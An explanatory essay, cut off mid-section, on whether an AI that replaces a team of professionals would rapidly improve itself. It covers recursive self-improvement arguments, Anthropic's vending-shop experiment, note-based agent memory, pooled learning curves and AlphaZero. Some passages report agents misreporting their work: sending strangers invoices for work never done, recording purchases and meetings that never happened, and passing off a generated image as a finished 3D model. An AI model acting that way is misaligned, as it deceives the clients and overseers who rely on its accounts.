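# Would an AI that replaces a team of professionals rapidly improve itself, and by what mechanism?

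## The claim, and what it assumes

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good described such a process in the 1960s, and for half a century it remained a subject for philosophers and futurists. By 2026 several start-ups were pursuing it as a business, and the large AI companies were discussing it openly, as the computer scientist Conitzer recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

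A popular version of the idea begins with jobs. An AI system that can do the work of a team of skilled professionals, people reason, must be clever enough to improve itself, and so it will soon leave the team far behind. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An AI system does everything that a team of skilled professionals does.
2. So the system is as able as they are.
3. Able people can improve a system of this kind.
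4. So the system will improve itself.
5. Each gain makes the next gain easier.
6. So improvement is rapid.

The word "able" changes meaning during the argument. At the start it means good at the team's job, but by the third line it means good at building AI, which is a different job that people do with special equipment. Whether this change is harmless depends on what kind of system has replaced the team and what it has access to.

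Arguments about catastrophic risk rely on the last two steps because those steps concern time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the capabilities of AI systems with the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. The paper adds that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control has failed, and that fairly limited systems can also be hard to control when enough of them are in use. So some danger remains even if AI never improves itself. The fear that people will have no time to notice and correct a problem does depend on the last two steps, but it doesn't require boundless improvement. The abstract of a philosopher's talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but still considers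 it credible that self-improvement could bring safety-relevant changes within a short time.

### An insurer replaces its claims team

Suppose an insurer employs ten people to settle home-insurance claims. They read each file, compare the damage with the policy, ring the builder, agree a sum and pass odd-looking cases to a fraud investigator. The insurer replaces all ten with an AI system rented from an AI company.

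The central part of the system is a model, a program that turns an input (here mostly text and photographs) into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A model that answers only once could not settle a claim, so the insurer needs an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools and can take many steps towards a goal. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and sequence of steps. All of this uses compute, the computing hardware and time used to train models, run experiments or run finished models.

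Suppose the system does the job as well as the ten people did. The first two steps then hold, at least for claims work. The next two are doubtful, because claims staff do not build AI, and matching their work is no evidence that the system can. The system also cannot access its own weights, which are on the AI company's servers, and it has no spare compute or training pipeline (the data, code and tests used to produce a finished model).

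Lack of means is the firmer obstacle. In a small experiment as an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its current environment. It did so after that single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still poor, which Conitzer attributes largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets little compute. A general model that settles insurance claims may thus know a good deal about building AI that claims adjusters don't, but it lacks the means to use that knowledge.

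### The claim at its strongest

A defender of the argument can concede that handling insurance claims would not lead a model to improve itself, but point out that the insurer rents a general model. The same weights that settle a burst-pipe claim can also write training code elsewhere. If the model can also do AI research, meaning the work of designing, training, testing and engineering AI systems, then it has the skill the claims team lacked, and the AI company has the weights, the training pipeline and the compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that already delegates a growing share of this work to its own models.

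The case is stronger because AI can be copied. Once a firm has trained one model able to do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its compute allows. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a threshold that the forecasters Davidson and Houlden defined in 2025, at which an AI company could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That comes to 900 researchers' worth of thinking for each person replaced. These figures are stipulated, and nobody has measured such a system, but they show why AI systems that are only as skilled as human researchers could still produce more.

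The AI's ordinary work may also contribute to its improvement. The insurer pays the AI company a fee and, where the contract allows, the company may also learn from the settled claims. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this route in its models. Higher economic output finances more compute and data collection, which may relieve shortages in AI research.

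This stronger form of the claim changes what "self" means. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a whole research and development system, including the models that do research, the processes that evaluate, train and deploy their successors, and possibly the human researchers. The insurer's agent is outside that system because the insurer is a customer. The agent improves when the AI company releases a better model, and the insurer contributes only fees and data to that improvement. We therefore learn little about the self-improvement loop from an AI replacing a claims team. We would learn more if the same model proved good at AI research.

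### Good's argument and the human counterexample

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most later writers date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Because the definition includes skill at machine design, Good does not have to infer that skill from ability at another job. The argument would not apply to a machine that beat every human at everything except designing machines, because it would not meet the definition, and a machine that equals ten claims adjusters is much further from meeting it.

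Even if an AI meets the definition, the explosion needs another premise. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as a succession in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that the succession depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The proportionality thesis is a more careful name for the fifth step of the chain.

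A program can improve itself and still not satisfy the claim. Yampolskiy's illustration is an optimising program that makes source code faster. Running it on its own code might yield a gain of 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second. After a few more rounds nothing is left to gain, even though each round improved the program doing the improving. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham and colleagues answer that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short.

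The claim also faces the objection that skilled professionals have not recursively improved their own minds. If human-level ability were enough for runaway improvement, the argument goes, we should have seen it in humans. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out this objection and a related one from the history of computing. For decades researchers built programs meant to learn without limit, but each one stopped improving at a disappointing level, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest. Sceptics called this hope of unlimited learning the bootstrap fallacy.

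The usual reply is that software can modify itself in ways people cannot. Yampolskiy lists among software's advantages that it can copy itself instantly and that its source code, unlike DNA, can be changed quickly. The point about copying is hard to dispute, since a model is a file and needs only hardware to run on. Editing is harder than it looked in 2015. Developers can still edit the scaffold and the training code directly, but today's models consist mostly of weights, and no engineer can read through billions of numbers and pick out the ones to change for better judgement. Developers change weights through training, which is costly and requires data and compute.

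Hall preferred to reply that one scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, but the scientific community has no obvious ceiling, and anyone who could build a machine of human-level intelligence could build one that emulates the community. This is a good reason to think that improvement can continue for a long time without better brains. It is a weaker reason to expect speed, because science took centuries to get where it is, through writing, instruments and institutions. The case for speed therefore depends on fast copies, and Hall was unsure how much they would achieve. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would take off. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay, similarly predicts that large numbers of human-level AIs at coding workstations would make progress but probably not cause a singularity.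 The claims office fits Hall's guess about the AI with an IQ of 100, because running its agent thirty times faster would clear the backlog without making the agent any better at settling claims.

### What people mean by the term

People disagree partly because they define recursive self-improvement differently. In a note published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, its researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sort the definitions in use. All of them involve some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people count any such feedback, others count only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others require the process to run without humans. Anthropic takes the last view. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that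 "we are not there yet".

Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on the definition. Under the loosest one, it has already happened if engineers have used one model to find a bug in the training of the next. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a definition this wide would cover almost any technology in human history. Under Anthropic's definition, nobody has achieved it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls an AI that autonomously builds its successor the "maximalist" version and a compounding speed-up of the AI laboratories the "prosaic" one. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, instead distinguishes an easy kind, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from a hard kind, in which an AI rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals.

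Autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. Progress could slow in a laboratory with no humans if each discovery were harder than the last, and it could speed up in a laboratory full of people if the models kept making them more productive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly points out that a highly autonomous workflow may feed very little back if its results fail evaluation or never reach the successor system. The METR researchers dropped the term for technical purposes and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute from outside.

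Yampolskiy says a recursively self-improving system must get "better at getting better", which is the most useful wording for following the chain. Buying more memory does not count because it does not make the system more skilled at improving itself, though engineering a faster kind of memory might. The definition at the start of this section follows the same idea and does not specify how fast the process runs or how many people take part.

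### What can change, and how to tell whether it matters

"The system improved" can describe quite different events. At least five things can change, and the claims office has a version of each.

| What changes | What it is | In the claims office | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Text that the system writes and reads again later | "For slow leaks, ask for a plumber's report first" | The agent itself |
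| Scaffold | The program around the model | A new step that checks the policy before the photographs | The insurer's programmers, or the agent if they let it |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | A new round of training on settled claims | The AI company |
| Training method | The procedure and code that produce the weights | A cheaper way to train the next model | The AI company's researchers |
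| Hardware | The chips and machines that everything runs on | A faster chip | Chip designers and manufacturers |

The claims agent can change what is listed at the top of this table and very little else. A change to its notes affects one office, while a better training method affects every later model the company trains with it. That includes any model that does AI research, where a gain is most likely to help produce the next one.

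To judge supposed self-improvement, it helps to ask what changes, what checks the change, whether the gain is kept, and whether the gain makes the system better at making further improvements.

The check matters because a change counts as an improvement only once something has judged it to be better. A checker is whatever makes that judgment, such as a test, a score, a user or a human expert. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same weakness in every branch of the field. Self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where no program can. Nearly all the work it reviewed improves a system against a fixed, outside standard. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it counts rely on a target that a machine can verify.

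Whether a gain lasts depends largely on where it is stored. Chen and colleagues note that a corrected answer is lost when the task ends, a weight update made for a single session lasts for that session, and changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. A system could therefore correct ten thousand drafts a day and be no better the next day.

Suppose the claims agent adds its line about plumbers' reports to its notes. The check on this change is poor, because a claimant whom the agent wrongly refuses may never complain, and the refusal then looks like a correctly closed case. The gain lasts as long as the agent keeps reading the notes. Next month it settles slow-leak claims faster, but it is no better at working out what to write in its notes.

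## An AI given a whole job: Anthropic's shop experiment and learning from experience

The example of the imaginary insurer assumed an AI that could do everything ten professionals did. Real systems get closer to that every few months, but in most paid work they still can't do everything professionals do. The most direct evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built from real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. By Scale AI's figures, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

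An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, about double the 8.3 per cent of Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. Part of that rise probably comes from the scaffold, since the testers added a second agent that criticises each piece of work as a demanding client would. Newer models have come out since, so 15.8 per cent is best treated as a lower bound on what current agents can do.

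AIs score higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which sets smaller and better-defined tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 47.6 per cent and GPT-5 had 38.8 per cent, counting ties, as TechRadar reported in *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The best agents on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5 per cent around the same time. Much of the difference must come from the assignments, because a freelance project may require an hour of work in animation software, while a GDPval task may require a memo.

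The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. These are Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their results against one another. An employer can use them to choose a model, but not to judge how much of the work it would do acceptably. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 69 per cent on a benchmark of business workflows.

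None of these tests measures whether an AI worker improves with practice. A freelancer drawing her fortieth floor plan for the same architect works faster than she did on the first, and she has learned the architect's preferences. The Remote Labor Index scores each project separately. Its rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent compares different models in different scaffolds, so it measures the progress of AI companies and test designers. To find out whether an agent gets better at a job, a test has to keep it in the same job over time.

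### Claude runs a shop

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop in a corner of its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

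Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees writing to it on the office chat system. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius's knowledge, also played the wholesalers. A month of shopkeeping produces more text than fits into a model's context window, the most text it can process at once, so Claudius had note-keeping tools and had to save anything it would need later in a file.

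The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

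The episode most relevant to learning concerned discounts. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, and one of them asked whether this made sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. The agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was handing them out again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the tendency was in the model's weights and continued to influence how it responded to each customer, despite the plan.

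### Who improved the shop?

The shop did much better later in the year. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) says weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. By then the business had added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. Whether the better results show self-improvement depends on where each change came from.

| What changed | Effect that Anthropic reports | Where it came from |
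|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7 | No separate figure | Anthropic trained new models |
| The stock system displays what each item cost | Less risk of selling at a loss | People supplied a tool |
| Customer records, a web browser, payment links, reminders | Easier comparison of suppliers; payment before ordering | People supplied tools |
| The agent must check price and delivery time before it quotes | Higher prices and longer waits, but realistic ones; among the most effective changes | People wrote a rule |
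| A "CEO" agent sets targets and approves spending | About 80 per cent fewer discounts, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits | People added an agent |
| A separate agent designs T-shirts and other merchandise | Many products made a decent profit | People added an agent |
| A laser etching machine | Some engraved tungsten cubes became profitable much more easily | Andon Labs bought it |
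| Fewer employees press for discounts | Fewer unwise deals | The customers grew tired of it |

Anthropic does not credit any of the main gains to a lesson that Claudius worked out and kept. The closest exception is the merchandise agent, which found a way to sell some tungsten cubes at a profit, though the etching machine helped. Even in the first phase, Claudius could respond to customers' ideas. For example, it started a pre-order service that an employee had suggested.

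The changes overlapped, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the newer models rather than the browser or the rules. Anthropic compares procedures such as the compulsory price check to institutional memory, which stops employees from repeating familiar mistakes. A human shopkeeper who had lost money on tungsten would probably have started checking prices unprompted, but in this experiment people studied the losses, worked out the remedy and wrote it into the agent's instructions.

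The shop remained easy to exploit. Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. According to an account of that trial printed in Hebrew by Globes, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, nearly 70 journalists haggled with the agent over three weeks. It gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy for marketing, and lost more than $1,000.

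Andon Labs has since taken the idea further. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubts humans could do much better. His company builds these systems, so his account isn't independent, but it fits the trend in Anthropic's figures. He also concedes that the AI performs better when the business is simpler.

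His harder case is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an agent called Luna manages. The shop started with $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Rent would explain about $30,000 of that, and plenty of new shops lose money in their first months. Luna's handling of staff is more revealing than the loss. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna replied with some version of "no worries". One employee said that she has to boss the boss because it forgets things.

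Agents that have to invent a business do even worse. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen businesses that AI agents devised and launched on the real internet. They had made twelve sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each given $300 and a computer, earned nothing in 72 hours. One sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done, and most put themselves into a sleep state for the majority of the time. Such trials are short and give an agent very little to learn from, since an agent with no customers can learn that its current offer doesn't sell, but not what would.

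### How an agent can learn while its weights stay fixed

Claudius did have a way to learn, since it could write notes. Many agents work like this, and the mechanism is simple enough to follow in the claims office:

1. The agent settles a claim, and the scaffold keeps a record of what it did.
2. A checker judges the result. A fraud investigator finds that the claim was sound, say, or a builder's final bill turns out twice the estimate.
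3. The agent writes down something worth keeping. It may be a fact ("this builder underestimates roofs"), a past case with its outcome, or a procedure for all claims of a certain type.
4. When a new claim comes in, the scaffold searches the store and puts the passages that fit into the prompt, next to the claim.
5. The model reads a longer prompt than it would have read a month ago, and so produces a different answer.

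The model is unchanged. If *f* stands for the model, *w* for its weights and *x* for the claim, the answer used to be *f*(*w*, *x*) and is now *f*(*w*, *x* + *m*), where *m* is the text from the memory store. All the learning is in *m*, so it takes little compute and is easy for a person to inspect and to copy to another agent. But the agent can learn only what can be put into words and fits in the context window.

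The search in the fourth step usually works by similarity. The scaffold converts each stored passage and the new claim into lists of numbers that represent their content, then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's. A claim for a stained ceiling may bring up an old case about a slow leak even if the two files share few words. The scaffold can place written procedures in every prompt, so they don't depend on this search. This is a large part of why rules helped Claudius more than good intentions did.

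Each step can fail. Ahead of a conference in 2026, another Andon Labs agent took orders from about 25 *Fortune* journalists at once. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several and recorded purchases it had never made. An agent that later trusts such a note will not place the order. Claudius's notes once recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. A human clerk can also misremember, but would usually notice that the goods had not arrived.

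The second step is the hardest to automate. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, tuned until it matched their verdicts on older models. The judge then passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33 per cent. The Center's explanation is that judging a floor plan or a 3D model properly requires opening it in the right software and examining it, which agents still do badly. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude. An agent that grades its own work this way will record methods in its notes that only appear to work.

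AI companies are at least improving the storage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a change to Codex, its coding agent. When a long session filled the context window, earlier models condensed the work into a summary, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. This helps most within one long assignment, and may not make an agent better at its fiftieth assignment than at its first.

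### Do agents get better from one task to the next?

Models can learn from experience when the tasks are alike. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let a model keep a file of useful methods as it worked through a series of problems, without telling it which answers were right. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10 per cent to 99 per cent. The model had found a short program that tries the combinations, saved it, and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on a set of competition mathematics problems by keeping algebraic insights from earlier questions.

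These are real gains from experience with fixed weights, and the jump in the Game of 24 is very steep. But once the file contains a program that solves the puzzle, further practice adds almost nothing. The program is no use for anything else, and it doesn't help the model find the next such trick. The source-code optimiser in the first section similarly ran out of gains after a few passes, though here nearly all the gain comes in one step.

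Longer memories cause problems of their own. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that regularly rewrote its whole file of lessons while it practised tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. When the file had reached 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next rewrite, the model cut the file to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had scored with no lessons. To prevent this, the researchers added and edited small separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that when agents retrieve a similar past case, they tend to copy what they did then, so an early mistake saved in memory produces more mistakes like it. Being selective about which cases to save helped.

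The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones probably keep better notes. The most current evidence on long jobs comes from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model has tools for notes and reminders, and has to deal with late deliveries, angry customers and suppliers who try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500 at the end of the year, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

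Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of deterioration. They stand out because they don't get worse, which is easier than getting better. The top score, averaged over five runs, has risen by about $822 a month, but this trend runs from one newly released model to the next. A direct test of learning would be to let the agent carry its notes from one simulated year into the next and compare the balances.

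A test with a simulated start-up that runs for 500 days supports the same conclusion. The Decoder reports in *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* that only three of fourteen models finished even their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. One of them, Claude Fable 5, made it to $47 million. Customer tastes and competitors keep changing in the simulation, so an agent has to keep revising its beliefs. The researchers found that no model kept up a coherent strategy over time.

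### Patel's argument

In his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this gap explains why AI has not replaced more office workers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) In his view, AI lacks continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after people start using it.

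Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show, to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and complained that they stayed at five. A new human assistant might also start at five, but she would notice what he changed, learn what his audience likes and be much better after six months. A model can learn much of this during a session but loses it when the session ends.

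He compares the usual remedy, improving the written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt. When a pupil plays a note badly, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the page and tries to play the piece cold. However good the page becomes, no pupil will play well, because much of the skill comes from trying, hearing the result and adjusting. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an episode in which the agent running Andon Labs' café ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, which suggests that an agent can lack even simpler knowledge. A written instruction can prevent that mistake, but a feel for how much bread sells on a wet Tuesday is harder to write down.

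Patel then considers what would happen if someone solved the problem. Unlike human workers, whose skills leave with them when they retire, copies of a model could pool what they learn. A single AI used across the whole economy would then be learning every job at once, and Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent in practice even if researchers made no further progress on its underlying methods. This fast route to very capable AI would not go through AI research, and it is the best case anyone has made for expecting rapid improvement from an AI that merely replaces a team of professionals.

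Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers whom Patel had interviewed, think AI companies can collect enough data on each kind of office work to train models for it, so automation would go ahead even if the models never learned on the job. Project Vend gives this view some support. People kept replacing the model and improving its tools, and that was enough to take a vending machine from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks, though the AI shopkeeper hardly learned anything itself. Patel replies that most jobs consist of small tasks that depend on context, and that nobody will build a training set for the habits of one office. Luna's shop, with its rota, neighbourhood and three employees, looks more like the work he has in mind.

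Others think that if context windows keep growing and models get better at deciding what to record, a well-kept file of notes might do most of what human learning does. The experiments above make this plausible for knowledge that can be written down and reliably checked, but doubtful for judgement. AI companies can also train a model's weights on records of finished work, which the next section covers.

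The second half of the argument depends on pooling lessons. Some lessons don't transfer, since one insurer's policy wording is useless to another. Legal restrictions may prevent companies from sharing others, and an insurer is unlikely to want its claim files to train a competitor's agent. Patel himself has also become more cautious about a sudden jump. In *Thoughts on AI Progress* (December 2025), he expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with early versions soon and human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years later. He no longer expects the first company that gets it working to pull far ahead of the rest.

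### What pooling a thousand agents' experience would buy

How fast would pooled learning be? In many industries costs fall by a fairly constant percentage each time total experience doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft manufacture in 1936, and 20 per cent per doubling is a common textbook figure. Suppose it holds for settling claims. After *n* units of experience the cost of a claim is then

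*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) × *n*^(−0.32),

where the exponent is the one that makes the cost fall to 80 per cent when *n* doubles.

If the insurer and its competitors run 1,024 agents that share everything they learn, the agents together gather 1,024 agent-years of experience in one year. That is ten doublings of what one agent gathers in a year. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings bring it to 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent of its starting level. A lone agent would need 1,024 years to gather the same experience, so the copies can learn far more in a year than a person could in a career.

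The next cut of the same proportion takes another ten doublings, and these start from a much larger base.

| Total experience, in agent-years | Doublings | Cost per claim | Time that 1,024 agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | about 9 hours |
| 32 | 5 | 33% | about 11 days |
| 1,024 | 10 | 11% | 1 year |
| 32,768 | 15 | 3.5% | 32 years |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1.2% | 1,024 years |

The pool needs about a million times the experience of the first agent-year to reach the last row. The insurers could get there sooner by running more agents, but getting there within the second year would take about a million of them, and there are not enough burst pipes for that many to work on. So pooling gives a very fast start followed by a long slowdown. Costs fall by two thirds in the first two weeks, and someone who saw only those weeks might well conclude that an explosion had begun.

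The calculation favours pooling in several ways. It assumes that a thousand agents learn a thousand different things, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its CEO agent had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper it was supposed to supervise. If half the agents' lessons repeat what others have found, the pool loses only one of its ten doublings, but if nearly all do, it loses most of them. The calculation also assumes that every lesson holds in every office, that sharing is instant, that the checker never rewards a bad method, and that costs can keep falling without a floor, even though a claims agent still has to wait for the builder to ring back. It could also understate the gains, because the 20 per cent figure comes from human industries and a system that learned more from each case would have a steeper curve.

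Patel's scenario would need a steeper learning curve to keep its pace, and handling claims does not obviously produce one. In the formula, experience lowers the cost of a claim but leaves the exponent at 0.32. For improvement to speed up further improvement, the agents would have to get better at learning from claims as well as at settling them, so that each doubling of experience cut the cost by a larger percentage than the last. A method for learning more from each case would be a discovery in AI research, and the agents are unlikely to make it by handling water-damage claims. The fees could pay for more compute, but that is a separate route to improvement.

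## Models trained on the results of their own work

Notes change what a claims agent reads, but they leave its weights alone. An AI company can go further and train the weights on the results of the model's own work. The methods for doing so all repeat one loop:

1. The model makes many attempts at a task.
2. A checker decides which of them succeeded.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
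4. The adjusted model makes the next batch of attempts.

This is roughly how Patel thinks a saxophone pupil should learn. The model doesn't need to see a good performance, so it can become better than anyone who might have taught it. Board-game programs did this years ago, and the speed of their improvement still shapes what people expect of self-improving AI.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo, a program that had begun by studying thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes its successor, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

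At each turn, a neural network looks at the board and produces a probability for every possible move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search program uses these to explore how the game might continue and returns its own probabilities, **π**. Because the search has looked ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules settle the result, *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's first guess towards the search's choice, and its forecast towards the real result. For AlphaZero, a more general version of the program, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the quantity that training reduces as

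*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²,

where *θ* stands for the weights. The first term grows when the forecast is wrong. The second grows when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search favoured, and the last discourages very large weights. A better network guides the search better, the search then plays better games, and those games train the next network.

After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It needed about five million games against itself to reach a superhuman level, according to a summary of the *Nature* paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and overtook the leading programs within hours.

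| Game | Program that AlphaZero overtook | Training time | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 |

Training took only four hours because DeepMind used a great deal of hardware. It used 5,000 specialised chips to play the games and only 64 to train the network. A single chip would have needed 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to play as many games.

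Board games also suit the loop unusually well. A short program can simulate Go perfectly, so a practice game is as good as a real one, and thousands can run at once. The program can also determine the winner instantly and without error. A model that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the practice gets harder as the model improves.

Progress slowed even under these conditions. In DeepMind's charts, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol has an Elo rating of about 3,700. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was well above that rating after three days. After 40 days it was above 5,000, ahead of AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player and was rated about 4,800. The last 37 days therefore added far fewer points than the first three.

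### Problems that a program can mark

The world has no rule book like Go's, but a program can still check some of a language model's work. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or run code against tests. Training on answers checked this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Suppose a model tries one problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. In a common version of the method, training makes the words of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

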